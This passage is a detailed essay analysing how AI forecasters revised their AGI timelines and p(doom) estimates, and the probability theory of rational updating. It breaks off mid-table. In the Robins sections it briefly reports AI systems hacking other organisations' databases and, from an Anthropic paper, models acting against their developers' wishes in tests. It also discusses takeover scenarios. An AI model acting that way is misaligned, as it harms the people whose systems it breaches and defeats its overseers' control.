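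Lifland's coding median moved from 2030 for the superhuman coder to 2032 for the Automated Coder. The Automated Coder is the easier milestone, so on a constant definition the delay was more than two years. For AGI, comparing his medians may overstate how far he moved. In April 2025 he reached his AGI median by adding one year to his coding median. By the time of the interview his coding median was 2032 and his AGI median was 2035, three years apart, although he expected the step between them to take only about 1.25 years at the median.

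The median time for a project can be longer than the sum of the median times for its steps. Suppose a project has two independent steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, but the chance that both take one year is only 36%, so the median for the whole project is eleven years rather than two. Lifland's distributions also have long tails, so some of his move from 2031 to 2035 may come from a better calculation based on the same beliefs.

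### The revisions of 2026

In its April update, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's Automated Coder median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The biggest reason was that both men shortened their estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). METR had released a new version of its measurements with a faster trend, and new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up with it.

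Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a human three years, with 80% reliability, and he now thought one year would do, citing the impressiveness of Opus 4.6. At a steady four months per doubling, this threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, which is roughly a third of his total shift. In his model the doublings speed up over time, so the real effect is probably smaller. Unlike the faster trend, which METR measured, the lower requirement rests on his impression of a model.

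Lifland and Kokotajlo put their own inputs into the same model, and the AI Futures Project has listed where they differ. Kokotajlo sets a lower reliability requirement for an Automated Coder than Lifland does. He also thinks the tasks it must automate are shorter, partly because they count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Lifland gives more weight than Kokotajlo to the older, slower trend. This accounts for much of the two-year gap between their coding medians.

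The swing towards shorter timelines was sudden. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes preparing a video about why experts' timelines were getting longer, and seeing opinion turn as he finished the research. He attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which convinced many programmers in December 2025 that they could leave an AI agent alone with a real project. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, changed much less abruptly. He reads the index as showing that progress sped up in September 2024 and continued at the faster rate, with GPT-5 on trend even though the public considered it a flop. If he's right, people lengthened their timelines in 2025 while progress was fast and steady, and some of what they took for a slowdown was disappointment with GPT-5.

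A published interview can also contain outdated forecasts. In the AXRP episode released in August 2026, Lifland gave AGI medians of 2030 for Kokotajlo and 2035 for himself, essentially the January figures. He warned that recent events had probably made their real timelines a bit shorter, and by August the group had announced shorter ones. Someone who logged his answers under the episode's release date would conclude that his median had moved later and then earlier again.

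The newest entry is the Q2.5 update, in which the AI Futures Project reports that timelines "got slightly shorter". The forecasters added two ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the uplift method, which in its simplest version uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus one. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

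The result is sensitive to the first number, the uplift. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees estimated about 4 in an internal survey. With the other two inputs unchanged, 1.04 gives about 44 months and 4 gives about 13. He chose 2 after weighing these sources and a private estimate from Greenblatt.

All three methods produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share a model of how fast AI inputs grow and the same people chose the parameters, though each method estimates what an Automated Coder requires in a different way. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while setting their parameters, but admit that Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his.

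Brendan Halstead, the third author, published his first forecasts in this update. The model gave about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly for "unknown unknowns". Lifland again set his own date later than the model's to allow for mistakes, but by less than in 2025 because he considers the new model better tested. He now thinks his April 2025 forecast of 2030 for the superhuman coder was closer to the truth than the model's December 2028.

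This update also changed the question the forecasters were answering. Their forecasts are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government stepping in to slow it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters had hardly thought about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. The older entries therefore mix answers to two questions, and nobody can separate them afterwards. A forecaster who expects regulation to delay AGI by several years could record a much earlier date after the Q2.5 update than in April without having changed their beliefs.

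### Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt

Ajeya Cotra's series is shorter, but she explained her changes in more detail. In 2020, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution, and when someone could afford it. She used the human brain as one guide. Her median was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 her median was about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036.

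The first change Cotra listed was to what she thought a transformative AI would need to do. In 2020 she had imagined that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers could quickly build the rest. She reasoned that if building an AI scientist would take the field ten more years, and AI developers then sped the field up tenfold, the work would take about one year. This is close to splicing, because the second forecast is partly about a lower bar. But Cotra put the change at the top of her list, so readers can allow for it.

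She also corrected her 2020 figure for how much computation a dollar buys, which was too low by a factor of nearly ten. She had assumed that this quantity doubles about every two and a half years, so the error equaled about eight years of projected hardware progress. The correction moved her median by less than that because she also expected spending and better algorithms to contribute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later attributed her forecast's biggest miss to algorithmic progress, the component she had spent the least time on.

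Cotra warned in both years that her numbers were volatile, and said of the first set that she would have given meaningfully different answers on different days. A reader noticed that the second set was oddly shaped, with 10% by 2026, only 5 more percentage points over the next four years, and then 20 more over the six years after that. Someone working from a single curve probably wouldn't have produced these numbers, so she may have chosen some of the dates separately.

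Cotra now works at METR, and her latest forecasts are short-term. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best AI systems would have a time horizon of about 24 hours at the end of the year, and she was 80% confident that it would be under about 40 hours. The best measured model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

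In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI systems would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does, told her that this seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6 came out, she wrote that 10% felt in the right ballpark *again*. The two published figures are the same, but she had apparently begun to doubt the estimate in between. She also gave a 5% chance of AI that beats top human experts by the end of 2026, according to a summary of the January post from Planned Obsolescence. In an interview with Wiblin, she said she expects this kind of AI in the early 2030s. That is up to a decade sooner than her 2022 median, though the 2022 forecast was for a different milestone.

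Ryan Greenblatt lengthened his timeline in his Redwood Research post on GPT-5, then shortened it within a year, by the spring of 2026, when he also corrected his ratio for easily checked tasks. In another Redwood post, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%.

Greenblatt's medians are less stable than his posts suggest. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, he gave early 2031 as his median for full automation of AI research. He soon moved it slightly later after thinking it through, and added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection as is apparent here". Another reader asked why his median had moved by two years when, by that reader's calculation, METR's latest trend would bring month-long tasks at 80% reliability only about six months sooner than his 2025 post had implied. Greenblatt answered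 that he now expected faster progress, which is close to something METR measures, and also more acceleration from AI itself and an earlier start to superexponential growth, which are not.

### What changed their minds

Benchmark results mostly brought forecast dates closer. They led Lifland to take ten years off his median in 2022, and they drove the revisions of April 2026. The main exception is GPT-5, which Greenblatt took as a sign of slower progress. This evidence is also getting weaker as it becomes more influential. METR's suite had only 19 software tasks that would take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra points out that the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a forecaster could read the result as a slight improvement or an enormous leap.

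Correcting errors moved forecasts in both directions, as one would expect from honest mistakes. Lifland's corrections to his model pushed his date later, while Cotra's correction to a hardware price and Greenblatt's to a misjudged ratio brought theirs closer. Corrections are the easiest cause of a changed date to check, because someone else can rerun the calculation.

Cotra's lower bar is the clearest case of an argument changing a forecast. Kokotajlo's move to 2028 in February 2025 looks like another, since he said the main reason was the argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. But he added that it probably convinced him because events such as the pretraining slowdown had already shaped his intuitions. People don't always know which of their reasons changed their minds, and the causes they state in a log are self-reports, just as their forecasts are.

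Lifland admits that spending time with people who had shorter timelines helped shorten his own in 2024. Kokotajlo reported a median of the end of 2029 after a good conversation with Greenblatt. In the Q2.5 update, he set his doubling time for uplift at 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, although his own reading of the survey data gave about 3.5. In 2022, Cotra noticed social pressure toward shorter timelines. Most of her social group believed in short timelines, and she constantly heard that hers were too long and very rarely that they were too short, although most economists would have said they were too short.

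Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it makes agreement among them less informative. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected the medians of well-known forecasters and found that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 had shortened their timeline. The comparison rounds the dates of their forecasts to four points in time and, as its author acknowledges, stretches the common definition of AGI to fit some of them. Even with exact dates and consistent definitions, a dozen similar updates would not be independent evidence, because the forecasters had seen the same METR results and new models and read one another's drafts. In a post on Anthropic's prediction, for example, Greenblatt thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion.

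## Published revisions of the probability of catastrophe

Most people who change their p(doom) publish only the new number, so readers can't tell whether they learned something, changed the definition or started giving more weight to other people's opinions. Liam Robins published the calculations behind both his estimates on his blog and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site with many readers who worry about AI. He published the first in June 2025, when he was a mathematics student at George Washington University. Just over a year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reported that his estimate had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% and explained what had changed.

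### Eleven claims

Robins borrowed his structure from Liron Shapira, host of the Doom Debates podcast, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within our lifetimes at roughly 50%. Shapira lists eleven claims that contradict the case for doom. Anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one, so he calls the list the "Doom Train" and asks guests where they get off. Robins estimated how likely each claim is to be true.

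| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| Humans will spot a misaligned AGI and stop it (merges two claims) | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| People can solve superalignment, the alignment of AI much smarter than themselves | 20% | 20% |
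| Once they solve it, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| Worrying about AI doom is bad epistemology | No number | No number |

Robins's 2026 estimate adds two routes to doom, one through hostile AI and one through friendly AI. He gives a 95% chance of AGI by 2040. He then gives a 49% chance that it won't turn against people, because intelligence makes it good (15%), it has no wish to take over (a quarter of the remaining 85%), or researchers solve superalignment (a fifth of what is left after that). In the other 51% of cases the AI is hostile, and people fail to stop it 70% of the time. After small reductions for the three 1% claims, the hostile route contributes about 33 percentage points. The friendly route contributes another 9, because he thinks a friendly AI still ends badly 20% of the time, for example by entrenching a dictatorship.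 The total, which is his inside view, is 42.22%. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 37.5%.

Only three of his estimates changed. He became surer that AGI would arrive by 2040, citing better AI agents and breakthroughs in mathematics, and this change alone would have raised the 37.5% to 42%. He also halved the chance that intelligence yields goodness, which on its own would have raised the figure to 42% too. He did this partly because his philosophical views had drifted and partly on evidence he calls fairly weak, that AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other organisations' databases. Finally, he came to think danger was likelier to appear gradually, because AI incidents over the year had been alarming without being catastrophic, and companies and officials had reacted to them. On its own, this would have lowered his inside view to 34%.

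A single percentage also does not show how his view of the better outcomes changed. His probability that humanity comes close to doom and then pulls back rose from about 7% to 15%.

### The discount for other people's views

In 2025 Robins thought his inside-view estimate of 37.5% was far too high, so he multiplied it by three numbers that he called Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. He chose 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters gave very low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed to think things would be fine. The result was 3.38%.

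Robins misapplied his own method by multiplying the probability, rather than the odds, by the Bayes factors. If he had used the odds, the same three factors would have turned 37.5% into about 5%. One reader noticed that his calculation could never give more than 9%, even if he had been certain of doom on the inside view. Another pointed out that the superforecasters' average of 0.12%, the basis for the 0.2, came from a study that deliberately sought out forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk.

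In 2026 he dropped two of the factors. He now thinks that most failed prophecies came from cranks, and that the only comparable warnings from leading experts about their own field concerned nuclear weapons. He argues that humanity's survival so far proves little, since nobody would be around to notice if it had ended. He calls his old reliance on developers and officials "incredibly politically naive", because people can miss a risk, or recognize it and proceed anyway.

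He kept the superforecasters but changed how he counted them. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gave this figure a weight of 60% and his own a weight of 40%:

0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42

The weight affects the result more than any of his eleven claims. With a weight of 80%, the result would be about 9%. If he had kept the 60% weight and averaged the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities, it would be about 5%. Robins says that he could easily have chosen another weight or a logarithmic method, and that he knows of no established rule for choosing. He had to choose one because he wanted a headline number.

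The two numbers he averages are also estimates of slightly different things. The survey asked about deaths, so a dictatorship that kept people alive wouldn't count towards its figure, though it could count towards his 42.22%.

### How much of the rise came from evidence

If Robins had applied his old factors to his new inside view, his p(doom) would have risen from 3.38% to 3.8%. Applying his new weighting to his old inside view would have raised it to 15.5%. The change of method therefore accounts for between 12 and 14 points of the 14-percentage-point increase, depending on which change one makes first. Robins also says that most of the increase came from changing his model.

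Robins changed his method partly in response to events, though. A year earlier, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate with Shapira, he had promised to weaken the factor for developers and officials if people inside AI companies began to signal that they were worried. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for government intervention to pace AI progress. He had also promised to change his mind substantially if superforecasters raised their estimates, and the 2026 survey showed a rise. Because he specified this evidence before it arrived, these parts of the revision are more credible than they would be if he had found the reasons afterwards.

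Other parts of Robins's revision relied on arguments he had already heard. A reader who worked in government had told him in 2025 to ignore officials' silence completely. In the debate, Shapira asked whether people in a world about to end in 2027 would also look back on a past without extinctions. Robins agreed that they would and raised the factor from 0.75 to 0.8, but did not drop it until 2026. He had also conceded in the debate that someone could plausibly argue him down to 15% on intelligence and moral goodness, which he later adopted.

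Before the debate ended, Robins had changed his three factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which gave about 8%. Multiplying by 0.4 is the same as giving 60% of the weight to someone whose estimate is zero, so he was already treating the superforecasters roughly as he did in 2026. He later removed the other two discounts.

Shapira found it suspicious that the original factors had led to 3%, which was also Robins's gut feeling. Robins replied that he had already been thinking along those lines, and that this had produced the gut feeling. Both accounts fit the numbers. Robins had written in his 2025 post that his guess before any arithmetic was 1 to 5%, and he warned readers to be wary of anyone whose long calculation matches their initial guess.

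### Four versions of one estimate

Robins first published a probability of 2.76%, then changed it to 3.38% in the blog version of his post eleven days after posting it there. The old figure remains in the title of the forum copy, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025), and in the web address of the blog version.

| Date | P(doom) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 2.76% | Original post |
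| 23 June 2025 | 3.38% | More doubt that AI will be aligned by default |
| 15 July 2025 | About 8% | Looser Bayes factors, during the debate |
| 6 August 2026 | 17.42% | New inside view, two factors dropped, 60% weight on superforecasters |

Robins made the June edit in response to a paper by Anthropic on "agentic misalignment", which described AI models acting against their developers' wishes in tests. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI will be aligned to human interests by default from 40% to 15%. That lowered the probability that AI won't try to conquer the universe from 50% to 25% and raised his inside view from about 31% to 37.5%. After the discount, the published figure rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

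Copying the blog's current title with its original date would give 3.38% for 12 June, before Robins believed it, and relying on the forum would miss the 3.38%. The safest way to log an edited post is to keep both numbers, each with its own date. The 15 July date is also approximate, because Doom Debates released the episode that day but recorded it earlier.

The 2026 post compares 17.42% with 3.38% and leaves out the 8%. Counting from 8%, the rise is about 9 percentage points instead of 14, so a third of the increase that Robins places in the past year had happened within about three weeks of the June edit. He may have seen the 8% as a remark in conversation and never adopted it. But he said it in public, with the three new factors, and someone who read only the two posts would miss it.

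In the debate he said that 95% error bars on his p(doom) would run from about one in a thousand to 80 or 90%. Every number in the table is inside that range, and the decimals come only from the arithmetic.

### Joe Carlsmith and Scott Alexander

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He soon withdrew this estimate as too low, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He attributed part of the change in his views to a discount he had stopped trusting.

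In an essay written after the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith describes years in which the arguments for AI risk convinced him intellectually but not at a gut level. He used to think this was an important signal, since gut instinct can be smarter than explicit reasoning, but he now gives it less weight because his gut kept being surprised by things he had already predicted. For example, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation while reading a paper in which researchers put 25 AI agents into a simulated town and the agents organised a Valentine's Day party. A friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it.

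This is a reason to distrust his intuition about how AI will develop, but less clearly a reason to distrust it about catastrophe. Someone can be repeatedly surprised by AI's capabilities and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Robins makes a similar inference when he suggests that superforecasters who underestimated AI progress may also underestimate AI risk.

Carlsmith doesn't think people should stay close to an old number just to be consistent. He writes that someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should just say "oops", as he has been doing himself about various things. He also argues that a rational person should rarely be able to foresee such a change.

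In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says he had a p(doom) of 20% before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause before it is too late for humans to stop a hostile AI, but he has kept his p(doom) at 20%. If a pause removed the danger completely, the 40% chance of one should lower his estimate to 12%.

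He gives two good reasons for not going that far. A pause is more likely in worlds that would have turned out well anyway, because long timelines and clear warnings help both diplomacy and alignment. A pause may also only postpone the danger, and delay doesn't lower a p(doom) that has no deadline. He thinks his real figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below once he accounts for the chance of one. He rounds both to 20%, partly because numbers like 18% annoy people. He admits that this might be "over-attachment to a certain number with socially useful properties", such as not sounding too high or too low.

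His stated p(doom) of 20% covers only the chance that the first AIs humans can't stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses most of its potential in some other way, for example under a terrible regime or after a nuclear war. The chance of either outcome is therefore 44%, more than double that figure.

Downward revisions can be just as hard to follow. In *My AI vibes are shifting*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum listed changes in various risks and lowered their p(doom) from 5% to 1%. A reader replied that it wasn't clear why these considerations added up to that drop.

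### Revisions in interviews

Most of the apparent change in Geoffrey Hinton's figures may come from which question he was answering. In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, he gave an independent impression above 50% and an all-things-considered view of 10 to 20%. PauseAI lists undated figures of 10% and "Kinda 50-50" for him, which look like a fivefold increase, but someone who held both of his METR views could give either figure on the same day.

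The event whose probability is being estimated also changes. An older copy of PauseAI's list describes Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction within 30 years if AI is unregulated. Fortune has reported his 10 to 20% as the chance of a takeover, and Axios has reported it as the chance of extinction. If he meant both, he must think that a takeover would almost always kill everyone. More likely, he or the journalists were using the words loosely.

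Robins and Hinton both lower their estimates to account for other people's views. Robins moves from 42% to 17% after deferring to superforecasters, and Hinton moves from over 50% to 10 to 20% after considering what others think. Only Robins says how much weight he gives those views, which lets readers work out what his estimate would be if he trusted the superforecasters less.

By late 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put his p(doom) at more than 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. His odds went from 4 to 1 against doom to more than 4 to 1 in favour, which multiplies them by at least 16. Robins's rise from 3.38% to 17.42% multiplies the odds by 6, and his inside view's rise from 37.5% to 42.22% by only 1.2. To justify Hendrycks's revision on their own, new facts would have to be at least 16 times likelier in a world heading for doom than in one that isn't.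 His two figures circulate without a definition, a deadline or the reasons for the change, so it is impossible to say whether he had such facts, reconsidered an argument or stopped deferring to someone.

Paul Christiano's most recent statement gives no probability. According to Axios, he wrote when he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". This resembles his 2023 estimate of about 50% for a takeover by human-built AI if nobody tried to prevent it, though "I expect" suggests a higher probability. It is weak evidence that he has become more pessimistic, because a lack of more robust alignment is a different condition from nobody trying to prevent a takeover. His old estimate of 15% assumed that people would try, so comparing the new statement with it would greatly exaggerate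 the change.

Verbal comparisons are even less useful for building a log. PauseAI reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers an AI catastrophe less likely than an asteroid. Axios quotes him as saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Many people think nuclear war is far more likely than a deadly asteroid impact, so a reader could read the later quotation as a large upward revision, but both statements are compatible with the same tiny probability.

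### Compiled lists

Lists of p(doom) values obscure revisions because a new entry usually replaces the old one. Hendrycks's earlier figure of 20% is known mainly because a note beside his later figure mentions it. Most people's entries have no such note, and existing notes can disappear. An older copy of PauseAI's list says that Vitalik Buterin's figure "specifically means AI takeover", but a copy that appears to be later omits this. He may have given a new figure with a different meaning, or an editor may have removed the note to tidy the page.

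Journalists' summaries have the same problem over much shorter periods. In the same week of September 2026, Axios published one article in which Dario Amodei put the chance of a bad outcome at 25% and another in which he put it at 10 to 25%, though nothing suggests that he changed his mind.

Tables of these estimates can give misleading dates. One online table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at 5 to 50% as of May 2025, but that is when somebody looked up the estimate. Legg gave it in a question-and-answer post on LessWrong in 2011, before the modern era of deep learning, so the table makes it look as recent as estimates formed after ChatGPT. The same table dates Christiano's 50% to a newspaper article of 3 May 2023, although he had published his fuller set of probabilities six days earlier.

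The table lists Holden Karnofsky at 10 to 90%, but this is the range of estimates he considered reasonable in other people, not his own estimate. It comes from a 2022 post about what would happen if companies developed transformative AI very soon, in which he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

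## When a change of probability is a rational one

Liam Robins's p(doom) rose fivefold in about fourteen months, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI has moved both earlier and later since 2018. A large revision can mean that someone learned a lot or that their earlier number was careless, and the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. Probability theory limits how people should expect their credence to change, though it doesn't determine what that credence should be.

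### The expected change is zero

Joe Carlsmith explains the limit with GPT-6, which was a hypothetical future model when he wrote. Someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their p(doom) today therefore has to be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

A rational person's present credence in doom equals the average of the two credences they might hold after seeing GPT-6, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Any other figure would contradict their own probability estimates. This equality between present credence and expected later credence is called the martingale property. It holds for any kind of evidence, however many ways it could turn out, because the total chance of doom is the sum of the chances that each outcome occurs together with doom.

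In this example the person's probability has an 80% chance of rising 8 points, to 50%, and a 20% chance of falling 32 points, to 10%. The expected rise and the expected fall are both 6.4 points, so the expected change is zero. The direction of the change is still easy to guess, and people often get this wrong. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests whether AI agents update rationally, describes the property as an agent's inability to predict which way its next update will go, but the paper's statistical test correctly uses the expected change.

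Carlsmith's simplest counterexample is a voter who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. The voter has a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point of confidence and a 1% chance of losing 99. Someone who thought that predictable updates were always a mistake might go to 100% before opening the paper, and would then be certain of something that has a 1% chance of being false.

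The rule applies only to people who trust their later judgment. A man with a fear of flying knows that his estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once he is in his seat, but this gives him no reason to raise it while he is still at home. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI, because by then he will have seen systems he can now only imagine.

Imagination is the weak point. Someone might guess in advance that a scary smart GPT-6 would put them at 20%, with 10% otherwise, which gives 18% today. Then the model comes out, they are frightened, and they go to 50%. Their arithmetic was fine, but they mispredicted their own reaction, and in principle it could cost them money. If they had agreed beforehand to sell, for $30 and only if GPT-6 turned out scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, they would have expected to hand over something worth $20. By the time they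 had to sell, they would have valued it at $50. (Collecting on the ticket is another matter.)

Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake in his 2021 report. He gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Dividing the first by the second, which he could have done when he published, gives about 8% as his implied chance of catastrophe if such systems arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that surpass humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that.

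### Worry that should grow

Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggested to Carlsmith a case in which a sensible person expects to become more worried about something they think probably won't happen. You are in a boat and are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile downriver will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 80% × 10% = 8%.

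You have an 80% chance of passing the one-mile point without seeing a sign, which would raise your credence to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing one, which would lower it to zero. The average of these credences, weighted by their chances, is still 8%, so you can't rationally move to 10% now, even though you'll probably end up there.

Some views about AI have the same structure. A person might think that AGI will probably arrive within a few decades, that it carries a small risk of catastrophe, and that nobody can learn much about the size of this risk beforehand. Their p(doom) should rise slowly as progress continues without an "AI winter", then drop if AGI turns out to be safe. Marta, by contrast, gives AGI by 2040 only a one in three chance, so her 10% probability of a takeover by 2040 will most likely fall gradually to zero.

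In the boat example, the missing sign justifies a rise of two points. A passenger who jumps to 50% after passing the spot must either have other evidence, such as the sound of a very big waterfall, or never have believed the 8%. A similar limit applies to AI. If someone puts the probability of catastrophe given AGI at 5%, the approach of AGI can raise their overall probability to at most 5%. Going higher requires evidence that AGI is more dangerous than they thought.

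Without a delay of this kind in the evidence, people should usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe. An atheist scientist, for example, becomes very slightly more confident each day that God does not appear before her in a tower of flames. Carlsmith applies this to his old 5% estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Someone who thought catastrophe that unlikely should have expected, on the whole, to see reassuring news and worry less over time, and he wishes he had asked himself whether he really expected this.

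People who are very worried about AI disagree about whether the danger would show itself early, and some think everything could look fine until shortly before disaster. That view is coherent, but it is still subject to the martingale property. If an alarming test result would raise your p(doom), a clean result has to lower it, though perhaps by much less. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard one worried person break this rule by saying that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort.

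### How far a credence can climb

The same property limits how likely a big rise can be. Let *c* be a person's credence today, and let *q* be the chance that it later reaches *x* times that value. Because a probability can't be negative, the expected future credence is at least *q* × *x* × *c*. It also has to equal *c*, so *q* can be at most 1/*x*. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. The bound also covers a credence that reaches the higher value and later falls back, because the argument still holds if the credence is measured when it first reaches that value.

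Robins went from 3.38% to 17.42%, a factor of 5.15, so in June 2025 he should have given himself at most about a 19% chance of ever reaching 17.42%. If we start from the roughly 8% he reached in his debate with Liron Shapira, the factor is 2.2 and the maximum is 46%. For his inside view, which went from 37.5% to 42.22%, the maximum is 89%.

A ceiling of 19% is weak evidence of irrationality, since things with a one in five chance happen all the time. But the chance could have been the full 19% only if every other path led Robins to a p(doom) of zero, so a consistent person would probably have given the rise a much lower chance. The bound is more informative for groups. If a hundred people had logged 3.38% and fifty of them were now above 17%, the group's average would have risen to at least two and a half times its original value. That could happen rationally if the same events had surprised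 them all, but they should have given it no more than about a 40% chance beforehand.

The bound applies to someone who starts with consistent probabilities and changes them only by learning about the world, but most of Robins's rise came from changing his method. An accountant who corrects a misplaced decimal point doesn't need to ask how likely the new total was given the old one. The small bound therefore counts against the earlier 3.38% and has little bearing on the 17.42%.

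This doesn't excuse every change of method. Robins had said in the debate which developments would make him loosen his discounts, so he could foresee some of the revision. If he had thought there was a 30% chance of those developments, and that they would take him to about 17%, his p(doom) in the meantime should have been at least 5%. If a forecaster has a rule for changing a probability, a consistent log has to account for the chance that the rule will apply.

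Anyone who gives a very low probability is also making a strong claim about their future beliefs. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. (Thorstad later called this too generous, and he doubts that estimating the risk makes good methodological sense.) Anyone who holds that credence consistently must be at least 99.99% sure that they will never reach 0.2%. Similarly, a sceptic might stay below 0.1% because the case for doom hasn't had proper peer review. If they think there is more than a 10% chance of a convincing paper in a top journal, and such a paper would take them above 1%, their beliefs are inconsistent. Someone 99.99% certain of doom must likewise allow at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

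The limit also applies to going back and forth, as with Paul Christiano's 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. A move from 33% to 66% is a doubling, so a rational learner has at most a 50% chance of making it. Moving back doubles the credence that things will go well, so the limit there is about the same. A rational learner would therefore have at most about one chance in a thousand of making five such round trips in a row. Someone who expects to make them anyway is describing noise in their own judgment, as Christiano was. Grace has suggested that this happens because people can hold only some of the relevant considerations in mind at once, and different ones come to mind on different days.

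### Movement and learning

Economists have turned this idea into a statistical test that doesn't require a judgment about the correct credence. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) observe that someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, also be getting more certain. They therefore compare how much a person's beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls.

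Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Going from 40% to 60% and then to 50% gives 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the credence. It is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty at the first entry minus the uncertainty at the last, and it is negative if the person has become less sure.

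For a rational person, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. For a single change from *p* to *p′*, movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *p′*). The first factor is known before the change, and the second has an expected value of zero by the martingale property, so the expected difference is zero. The same holds for the sum of many changes. If the question eventually resolves, the final uncertainty is zero, so expected movement over the life of the question equals the uncertainty at the start.

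Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
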